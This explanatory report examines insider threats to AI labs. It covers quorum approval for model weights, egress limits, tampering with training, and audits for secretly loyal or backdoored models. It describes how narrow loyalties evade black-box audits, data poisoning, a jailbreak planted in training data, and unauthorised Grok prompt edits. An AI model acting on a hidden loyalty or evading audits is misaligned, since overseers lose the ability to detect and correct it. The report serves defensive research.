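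Holders can also misuse their power to refuse. One resentful employee can stop the lab's work if all five holders must approve access. With a 3-of-5 quorum, blocking access takes three people, because the other two are too few to approve it.

The corruption figures depend heavily on the assumption that holders are compromised independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single event, such as an order from a shared boss or a flaw in the type of security key they all carry, compromises all five holders. The total chance of corruption for the 3-of-5 quorum then rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared event. Choosing holders from different teams, offices and reporting lines, or giving them different equipment, would help more than going from five holders to nine, which would hardly reduce the risk.

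### Missile crews and the internet's root key

American nuclear forces have used two-person rules for decades. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre normally has to do the same before the missiles launch. The rule also covers maintenance, and some places are "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or certain of its parts.

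The Pentagon requires both people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. This is a stricter standard than having two people present, and few AI labs could meet it by assigning whoever is free. Launch officers can also verify an incoming order independently by comparing it with sealed codes, whereas a lab's approver may have only a sentence that the requester wrote. The lab could come closer to the military arrangement by having the approver check each request against a work order from someone other than the requester.

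The American two-person rule applies to the crews who carry out a launch order. The president can order a launch alone. No unauthorised launch has ever taken place, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule.

The internet's root key is a closer technical precedent. Computers rely on it to check that answers from the internet's domain name system are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Since 2010 it has held a ceremony about four times a year to sign the working keys for the coming months with the root key.

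At each site, seven trusted volunteers from the internet community, none of whom work for ICANN, hold the keys to deposit boxes containing smart cards. Three of the seven cards are needed to activate a module. A separate group of seven holds shares for restoring the root key from backup after a disaster, and five of those shares are needed. On the assumptions in the table above, a 3-of-7 quorum has a 0.4 per cent chance of corruption and is almost always available, while a 5-of-7 quorum is far safer but available only 97.4 per cent of the time. The stricter quorum makes sense for restoring the key because that should almost never be necessary.

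The ceremonies follow a published script, and ICANN streams them live, so both the approvers and the public can check each step against the script. A lab can't broadcast its work on model weights, but it could write a script for each sensitive operation and let an independent observer check the work against it.

Ordinary problems can disrupt ceremonies. In February 2020, a safe that wouldn't open delayed an ICANN ceremony by several days. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented travel, volunteers sent their box keys to staff and took part remotely, and ICANN signed enough working keys to last nine months. ICANN could plan around the disruption because it needs the root key on only a few days a year. AI labs use their weights all the time, so they can use ceremonies for rare events, such as exporting a model or replacing the key that protects it, but not for everyday work.

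### What an approved person can do

Requiring a colleague's approval controls who gets access to the weights, but not what they do with it. An engineer who gets approval for an hour of access to fix a fault may be able to spend that hour copying the weights, even if the colleague had good reason to approve the request. To guard against this, a lab also has to limit what the engineer can do during that hour.

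One limit is on how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this egress limit built into hardware, so that it holds even if a thief controls the software and nobody notices the theft. The limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave. If a lab needs to send out 100 megabytes per second, the limit can't be lower than that, and at that rate a thief could copy out a two-terabyte model in under six hours. To keep the limit low, a lab can process outputs inside the enclave and send out only what people need, such as the model's final answers without its working notes.

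The draft makes a necessary exception to the egress cap for larger transfers between enclaves, which travel on encrypted physical media. One drive could carry in an afternoon what the network would take weeks to send, so the two people who authorise such a transfer can bypass the cap if they also control the drive's key. A lab could prevent this by having a different group hold the key at the destination.

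Labs can also limit which code can use the weights. Because engineers can't code interactively inside an enclave, two people can approve a particular program instead of giving someone an hour of unrestricted access. The chips check the program's signature before they run it. If the approved program only measures the model's accuracy, the engineer who runs it can't switch to copying the weights partway through.

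Individually signed programs can still be unsafe in combination. One approved program might write part of the weights to a temporary file for debugging, and another might send temporary files out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current hardware lacks ways to prevent it. They suggest having the chip accept operations only in an approved order, or allowing only larger, pre-assembled operations that the lab has checked for leaks. They list as an open question whether either approach is feasible for ordinary training and research.

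These limits do less against the other two abuses. Answers from a model without guardrails are short enough to pass under any workable egress limit, and a signed program can tamper with training if its reviewers missed the change.

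## Protecting training from the people who run it

Controls on who can open the weights do little against tampering, because a tamperer doesn't need to take anything out of the lab. Encryption protects the weights whether or not someone has tampered with them, so a lab could keep its weights secret and still release a model that one of its own staff had altered. The people best placed to tamper also need their access to do their jobs, since they choose the data, write the code and launch the training runs.

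In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that governments and AI companies have neglected integrity, the protection of models against unauthorised changes. They know of no framework for tampering equivalent to RAND's Security Levels. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls.

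### How a model could serve one person

Some tampering is easy to notice. Making a model less capable lowers its test scores, and testers can find a general political slant by asking the model about politics many times. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

A secret loyalty can be even harder to guard against. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call the actor that a secretly loyal model serves, such as a foreign state or an executive at the lab, its "principal". Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, separates how often a loyalty is active from how freely the model acts on it. The possibilities range from a model that does one fixed thing when given a password to one that looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides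 for itself how best to help its principal.

Suppose a model drafts reports on AI companies and plays down one company's failings, but only when the reader works for a regulator. Ordinary users would never see this, and the regulator would see a reasonable-looking report. Standard tests would probably miss it too. If one conversation in a million meets the condition, a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including one that does.

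Researchers have already trained models with narrow loyalties. Broad loyalty requires a model that can scheme on somebody's behalf, and Banerjee and Aarne thought existing models could not yet do this but might soon. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* likewise predicts catastrophe only from much more capable AI. But waiting is risky, because labs increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote, and a loyal model could pass on its loyalty that way.

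### Checks at each stage of training

Training begins with a program adjusting the model's weights over many steps, using a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour with a smaller set of examples. Many of the checks below come from Banerjee and Aarne. The middle column is an inference from how labs usually divide the work.

| Stage | Who can change what | Main checks |
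|---|---|---|
| Data | Data teams and suppliers can add, remove or relabel documents, and outsiders can plant text on public websites | Records of where each item came from, and two people's approval for changes |
| Code | Engineers can change the training program and the filters that clean the data | Review by a second person, and signed changes |
| Training run | Operators can change settings, or restart a run from different weights | Automatic logs, and signed copies of the weights at regular intervals |
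| Fine-tuning | A small team chooses the examples and scoring rules | Approval by a separate team that reads the data |
| Evaluation | Testers can choose, drop or misreport tests | Independent audits with access to the weights and training records |
| Deployment instructions | Product engineers can change the text that the lab adds to every conversation | The same review and signing as for code, and publication |

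These checks work best with separation of duties across the stages. A person who selects the fine-tuning examples, launches the run and chooses the tests can tamper alone and then approve the result. Dividing the work among three teams makes tampering harder, provided each team can see what the others did and refuse to continue.

A record of data origins should include the address and date of each web page and, for text written by an AI model, the name of the model. The name matters because a model can pass a trait to another model that started from the same base, through text that seems unrelated to the trait. A reviewer could read every word of such text and find nothing wrong.

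Filtering the training data isn't enough either. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). If someone added 250,000 malicious documents, a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of them would still let 250 through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003 per cent of a frontier model's training data. Once somebody finds a malicious document, a record of the data's origins shows who added it and what else came from the same source, though the record doesn't identify malicious documents itself. It has to cover the data that the training run actually read, since an earlier list would miss later additions.

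Banerjee and Aarne also suggest using storage that nobody can overwrite and planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. They would divide the filters among separate teams so that no insider understands all of them. But they acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power among the few researchers who know how the filters work.

The system should refuse any code change that only its writer has approved. A lab can have engineers sign each change and can also sign the finished program, which lets it check that the program came from the approved code. Anthropic did both in 2025, but its description of the extra reviews does not mention training data. A signature doesn't show that the reviewer understood the change.

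Insiders have their biggest advantage over outsiders in fine-tuning. An outsider can tamper with the main training data without entering the lab. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider can't control which planted text the lab uses. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, and an insider may also know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne think labs probably check this data less strictly than text from the internet.

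Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a separate team to read, which helps against crude tampering but may not stop a careful attacker. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to remove the malicious examples even though researchers had told it how the attack worked and what the altered model would do. A lab therefore also needs to know who or what produced each example.

### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

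A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Here is a toy version for a model with four weights: 3, 1, 4 and 1. Multiply each weight by its position in the list and add the results:

(1 × 3) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 21

If someone changes the third weight from 4 to 5, the fingerprint becomes 24. Anyone who wrote down 21 can tell the file has changed, without keeping a copy of it.

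The toy version is easy to defeat. Changing the weights to 6, 2, 9 and 4 produces a different model with the same fingerprint, because they also add up to 21. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a number of up to 78 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody took the fingerprint, but not that nobody tampered with the training. If an employee tampers with the fine-tuning data in March and the lab fingerprints the model in April, the tampered model will still match in May.

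Fingerprints are most useful between testing and release. Without them, an insider could give the testers a clean model and release a different one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that the lab regularly check its running models against the approved fingerprints. They would prefer the hardware to enforce this check, which would make it harder for an administrator to fake the result. The lab should also keep the approved fingerprints out of reach of anyone who can replace the weights, since someone who can change both could hide the swap.

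Legitimate changes to the weights also alter the fingerprint. Labs often convert finished weights to a more compact format to make the model cheaper to run, and the converted file has a new fingerprint. A second team should be able to repeat the conversion and get the same file. Otherwise, an insider could swap in different weights and attribute the new fingerprint to the conversion.

During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to check against. A lab can save copies along the way, but saving one at every step is impractical. For a two-terabyte model trained over 100,000 steps, that would fill 200,000 terabytes, while a copy from every thousandth step would fill 200. An auditor could then choose two neighbouring copies, rerun the training between them from the recorded data and settings, and check whether the result matches the later copy. But even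 without tampering, two runs with the same data and settings can end with slightly different weights, so a mismatch isn't proof of it. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on exactly repeatable training to solve this.

### The 2026 experiments on narrow secret loyalties

If the earlier checks fail, auditors have to find the tampering in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors can do this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained a secret loyalty into versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

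Each model encouraged users to take extreme, harmful action in favour of a particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Each model did so in about 70 per cent of 200 test conversations that met this condition. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent when the user was not extreme, and at most 1 per cent when an extreme user favoured somebody else.

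Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, which use only a model's responses, not its weights. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model, at several levels of knowledge about the loyalty. None of the techniques worked when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. The table shows how often the techniques revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew the name but not the condition.

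| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

These rates are low per attempt, but an auditor can ask more than once. If a question works 10 per cent of the time, 30 independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. A real auditor would find it harder to recognise that success than Lamerton and Roger did, since they checked the answers by hand and already knew what they were looking for.

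They also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data with a much smaller share of loyalty examples: 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent. The loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations. Asking directly revealed it in at most 3 per cent of attempts, even with the politician's name, and the other four techniques never revealed it.

An automated auditor called Petri, which holds its own conversations with a model, did no better without the name. With both the name and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its 20 conversations with each main model. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, more than the version trained to be loyal. Small models sometimes help with extreme requests whoever benefits, so an auditor has to repeat the test with other names before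 concluding that a model favours one person.

Knowing whom to suspect makes an audit much more practical. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of principal and condition, with perhaps 20 audits for each. That comes to 20,000 audits for 20 people and 50 conditions, and 20 million for 1,000 of each. An audit for insider tampering can start with a short list of the people who could have changed the training and those they answer to. It would miss a loyalty to anyone not on the list.

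Checking the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted data sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, rate how concerning each conversation was.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
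| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One such example should be enough to start an investigation. The samples probably contained about 12, six and three loyalty examples, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample. At that rate, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

The examples in this experiment were also unusually easy to recognise because they openly encouraged political violence. A loyalty that only softened criticism of an executive would leave much less obvious traces. But the loyalty in the experiment needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples. If a subtle loyalty needs at least as many conversations, a monitor has more chances to detect it.

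White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, may work better than black-box questions. *LoyalLens*, a small software project, found almost nothing with black-box questions but distinguished a loyal model from a clean one by comparing their internal activity. This requires a clean model, which a lab may not have if it doesn't know when the tampering began. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead proposes training a reference model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text. The hidden behaviour doesn't appear in that text, so the reference model never learns it, and the two models differ most where the behaviour is active. The method detected backdoors, deliberate underperformance and censorship of particular topics.

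Comparing a model's answers to nearly identical prompts can also help detect secret loyalties. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, an entry in a July 2026 hackathon, describes giving a 7-billion-parameter model business scenarios that differed only in the company's name. The model denied any loyalty when asked, but recommended stricter scrutiny for one company than for the other. This is only weak evidence that the approach works, because it comes from one model tested over a weekend.

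It is unclear how these results carry over to frontier models, which are far larger. A more capable model might conceal a loyalty better, or it might act on the loyalty more consistently and so be easier to catch. The three model sizes don't answer this question, because with 30 attempts per technique the differences between them could be due to chance. Lamerton and Roger's models also showed the behaviour less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests. The researchers expect that a well-funded attacker could close this gap.

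### The changes to Grok's instructions

An employee can change a model's behaviour in minutes, without any training, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a lab adds to every conversation. In 2025, employees at xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, did this twice without proper approval.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI apparently had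 some form of review.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this person had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes.

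xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person or explain how they got around the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped them.

In July, after Grok produced antisemitic replies, xAI blamed an instruction in its prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction did not appear in the prompts xAI had published, despite its promise to publish them. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever the live prompt changes. Publication is a useful check only if the published text is the text in use. A lab could let an independent auditor verify this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two texts.

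Other labs publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI was still publishing system prompts and that Anthropic published the ones for Claude's website and mobile apps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems.

Users caught both unauthorised changes because the effects were public and crude. They could not have seen a similar change to a model that only the lab's staff use. For internal models, the lab has to give somebody outside the product team the right to read every prompt and its history.

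Grok also shows that favouritism doesn't prove tampering. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model knowing who made it. An auditor who finds that a model favours an executive still needs the training records to work out whether anyone intended it.

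### When the code reviewer is an AI model

In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude was helping to review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to recheck small updates to approved changes. The company wanted stricter reviews without slowing its engineers down. AI has since taken over much more of the work, so that description is too old to show how Anthropic reviews code now. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. If Claude also reviews such code, the same model may be both writing and reviewing changes that are meant to involve two parties.

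An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, doesn't get tired, and has no friendship with the engineer to protect. If a lab produces more code than its staff can read, the realistic alternative to AI review may be hardly any review.

A second review adds less protection if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful changes, two independent reviewers would together miss 1 per cent, while two copies of the same model might miss nearly 10 per cent. The same applies when a model reviews its own code, because whatever led it to introduce a flaw may also lead it to overlook that flaw.

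Who controls the reviewer matters as much as how well it detects harmful changes. An engineer who can edit the reviewer's instructions, choose which version runs or overrule its decision can effectively approve their own work. The same is true of an engineer who can resubmit a rejected change indefinitely. If the reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful changes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten slightly different versions gets through is about 65 per cent. The lab should therefore keep rejected versions and have a person look at repeated attempts.

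The most serious problem is when the reviewer comes from the training pipeline it is supposed to protect, because someone who can tamper with that pipeline can make the reviewer ignore their changes. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 malicious examples planted a backdoor in a safety filter without weakening the filter enough for testers to notice. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring tools from an independent source.

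Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and use the models to check each other's work. A lab that checked its training this way through a competitor's online service would have to send the competitor its training code, which is a security risk. It could instead run another developer's openly available model on its own machines. That model may be less capable than the lab's own, but an insider who tampered with the lab's training would not automatically control it.

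AI review of changes to training data, training code or release approvals should supplement a second person's approval, not replace it. The AI reviewer's instructions and version need the same protection, because anyone who can change them without a second person's approval can decide what the reviewer will miss.

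## How multi-person approval fails

A second person's approval protects a lab's weights or training only if that person would refuse a bad request. Approvers may not look closely, may not understand what they are reading, or may be afraid to say no. People can also bypass approvers by borrowing a login, relying on an old exception or declaring an emergency. Researchers have measured some of these failures in hospitals, where nurses have checked medicines in pairs for decades.

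### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad requests. If a second reviewer is just as good and judges each request independently, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Now suppose the second reviewer simply follows the first half the time. In that half the pair misses 20 per cent, and in the other half it misses 4 per cent:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

Out of 1,000 bad requests, a single reviewer lets 200 through, the independent pair 40 and the deferential pair 120. Deference therefore halves the benefit of adding a second reviewer. Adding a third reviewer who also follows the others half the time only reduces the number to 72, so two independent reviewers stop more bad requests than three who often copy each other.

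Reviewers can also miss the same requests without copying each other. Suppose 10 per cent of bad requests look normal to every reviewer, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest. One reviewer still misses 20 per cent, but two who never speak to each other both miss about 11 per cent. They need better information about each request to improve on that figure, because they already work separately.

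All these figures assume that both reviewers want to catch bad requests. In two-party control, one of the two people is the requester. If the requester is the thief, only the approver is reviewing, and the 20 per cent figure applies. To reach 4 per cent against a dishonest requester, the lab needs two independent approvers besides the requester.

### What hospitals learned from double checking

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses independently, without hearing from the first nurse what the answer should be. A second nurse completed a check on more than 93 per cent of them, but only 36 checks (1 per cent) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other some of the details to be checked, such as the drug's name.

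The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with these checks and 71 without them, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions on the ward, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, at an estimated cost to the hospital of 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. Independent checks were so rare that the study could not show whether they work.

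For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a check. They asked for one on about a quarter of those doses, and made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. The nurses didn't choose at random which doses to have checked, so the check may not have caused the difference. But a nurse who asks for help because something seems uncertain may well get more attention than one who needs a signature.

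Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one. Nurses carried out the required check in 52 to 97 per cent of cases. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, agreed in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that good studies are scarce, but wanted hospitals to keep independent checks and use them judiciously.

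Randomised trials are somewhat more encouraging. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarises a simulation in which 43 pairs of nurses handled medicines with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check noticed an error, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. The benefit is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed to notice an error.

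Systematic cross-checks between doctors are closer to a second opinion. Six emergency departments each used them for one ten-day period and went without them for another. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports fewer adverse events among the 1,680 patients when doctors cross-checked. The reduction was mainly in near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*.

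Checks by a second person can turn into formalities. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or having no free colleague, or because they thought the check was unnecessary. Each nurse may also leave the responsibility to the other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who watched nurses on children's wards called these checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in rechecking an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

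Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based audits improved compliance in some hospitals, but only four of the 14 studies tested any remedy. Precise instructions seem to help more than general ones. In a checklist experiment, adding a specific instruction to check the patient's identity raised the detection rate for identity errors by 65 percentage points.

### Code review, and how far errors resemble abuse

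Software review is closer to what approvers at a lab do. A 2013 study of code review at Microsoft by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird drew on observation, interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. Developers and managers mainly wanted reviews to find defects, but the comments were about defects less often than expected. Good reviewing depended above all on understanding the change. In an experiment published the same year, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application that had seven known flaws. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them.

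These studies are a good guide to how tired, busy or deferential checkers behave, but two differences suggest that approvers at a lab would detect abuse less often than nurses detect errors. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial isn't trying to hide it, whereas a dishonest engineer can write a plausible reason for a request, learn which approvers read carefully, and wait for a busy afternoon. Errors are also common enough for nurses to know that they happen, while an approver may never see a malicious request in an entire career.

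Requiring a second person's approval can deter a thief from making a request at all, but it can't deter an honest mistake. Nobody has good figures on how often this deterrence happens. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in Carnegie Mellon University's guide to insider risk, recommend separation of duties and draw on more than 3,000 insider incidents. Those incidents all ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, so they can't show how many people gave up because a colleague would have had to approve their request.

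### Approvers who don't look or can't judge

Approval becomes a habit when nearly every request is legitimate. An approver who has said yes 500 times without a problem has little reason to read the next request closely, and may not have time to. If each request took 6.4 minutes, as for the Sydney nurses, 40 requests a day would take more than four hours.

Records can reveal routine approval by showing that people decided within seconds and never opened the linked work order. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests probably deserve approval. The most direct remedy is to require fewer approvals so that people can concentrate on exports, models without guardrails and changes to the access rules. No second person then checks the other actions. A lab can also make approvers answer a specific question, such as which files the requester will open, though this adds time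 to every request.

An attentive approver from an unrelated team may still not understand the request, and the approval log looks the same either way. Indirect signs of uninformed approval include approvals far outside a person's field and approvers who never ask questions. A lab can choose approvers who know the work and require requesters to state the exact command and its expected result. These measures take time that specialists would otherwise spend on their own work.

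### Approvers who can't or won't refuse

A subordinate who refuses a manager's request for approval may put their own pay or promotion at risk. Approval by a manager can also fail, because a manager who told an employee to make a request is unlikely to refuse it. A lab can find both patterns by comparing the approval log with the organisation chart from the day of each request. It can also check whether people refuse senior requesters less often than junior ones.

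The remedy is to require an approver from another reporting line, and the system should enforce this automatically. Such approvers usually know less about the work and take longer to decide. The rule also stops working at the top, where every reporting line ends with the same chief executive.

Collusion needs two people who agree to abuse the system, or one who forces the other, as the thieves did with the bank managers in Belfast. Records may show the same pair matched unusually often, or a requester who withdraws requests until a particular colleague is assigned. But chance produces such patterns too. If 200 employees each made 100 requests in a year and the system assigned approvers at random, about six honest employees would get the same approver five times or more.

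Random assignment makes it harder for conspirators to choose each other. US government security guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their SL5 draft, also advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation breaks up pairs who have learned to trust each other, but the lab has to train and vet more approvers, and each new group has to learn what normal requests look like.

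### Ways around the approver

Shared credentials let one person both make and approve a request. An approver going on holiday might leave a security key with a colleague, much as Linwei Ding had a colleague scan his badge. The log then contains two names, so the rule appears to have worked. The sharing usually shows up in other records, such as a request and an approval from the same laptop, or an approval by somebody who was on a plane at the time. A lab can tie each key to a fingerprint and refuse approvals from the requester's device. For the most sensitive areas, Thiergart and colleagues want double-door entrances that admit one person at a time and prevent credential sharing. These measures cost money and sometimes lock out honest staff, so the lab also needs enough approvers that nobody feels obliged to lend a key.

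Standing exceptions usually start for a good reason. An automated job can't wait for a person, or a team needs uninterrupted access for a month, and then nobody cancels the permission. In May 2025, exceptions came first on Anthropic's list of unfinished security work, and the company also wanted better metrics to make sure staff resolved them on time. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were or whether any involved the weights, but the list shows that they were a real problem even at a lab that already had two-party control.

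A permitted exception doesn't set off an alarm, so the access log alone won't reveal the problem. The lab needs a separate register that lists an owner, a reason and an expiry date for each exception. It should check for old entries and for access that matches neither a request nor an exception. Two people should approve each renewal, though renewals can also become routine, and some legitimate work will break when an exception lapses. Even if careful approvers review 98 per cent of access, the exceptions matter because a thief can seek out the other 2 per cent.

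Emergency access exists because systems sometimes fail while approvers are asleep. The guidance in the SL5 draft tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. But anyone who can claim to need emergency access may be able to misuse it, and an engineer could even cause the fault that justifies it.

Emergency access is suspicious when there is no matching fault, or when one person declares far more emergencies than others on the same rota. Several people should get an alert as soon as someone uses the emergency route, the access should expire quickly, and someone who wasn't involved should review every use. That review takes staff time and comes too late to recover stolen weights, so the route should allow only the actions that repairs need. Restarting a server or shutting down a model can be urgent, but it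 is hard to think of a fault that one person could fix only by exporting the weights. Tight limits will occasionally slow a repair.

### One person who blocks urgent work

A rule that requires everyone's agreement gives each approver a veto. An approver may use it out of malice or resentment, or just out of caution, since colleagues are more likely to blame an approver for a theft than for a delay. The signs in approval records are long waits, refusals without reasons, and one approver who refuses far more often than others given similar requests, though that approver may be the only one who reads the requests properly.

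A lab can require a quorum smaller than the whole group, or send a blocked request to another approver. Either option gives a dishonest requester another chance. If each approver independently misses 20 per cent of bad requests, a requester who can try a second approver after a refusal succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and one who can try three succeeds 49 per cent. The next approver should therefore see the earlier refusal and the reason for it. Urgent actions that make things safer, such as cutting off a suspected thief's access, shouldn't need a second approver.

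### Sagan's case against adding more guards

Adding a third person because two can fail may make approval less secure. After the September 11 attacks, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, who later co-wrote the guide to insider threats, warned that more guards could make those sites less secure. He described three ways that backups can backfire, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument.

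An extra component may cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan uses aircraft engines as an example and assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine has a 10 per cent chance of failing, which is far too high but makes the arithmetic easy, and the aircraft can fly on one. The chance of a crash is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two, 11.5 per cent with three and 15.1 per cent with four. The second engine makes a crash less likely, but each one after that makes it more likely, because the added risk of fire outweighs the reduced risk of losing all power. One disloyal guard can have the same effect as an engine fire by letting the attackers in.

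Unlike engines, people also know they have backups, so a guard who expects colleagues to respond may pay less attention. Sagan calls this "social shirking".

The third danger is overconfidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal in its booster. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold impaired both seals, and the shuttle exploded. Sagan's reading of the decision as overconfidence is disputed. The official inquiry put more weight on pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasized engineering rules under which people had come to treat danger as normal.

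### What the critics changed

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004), later Sagan's co-author, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned Sagan's numbers, pointing out that there was no public data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also started at 75 per cent but multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, assuming the guards act independently.

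| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

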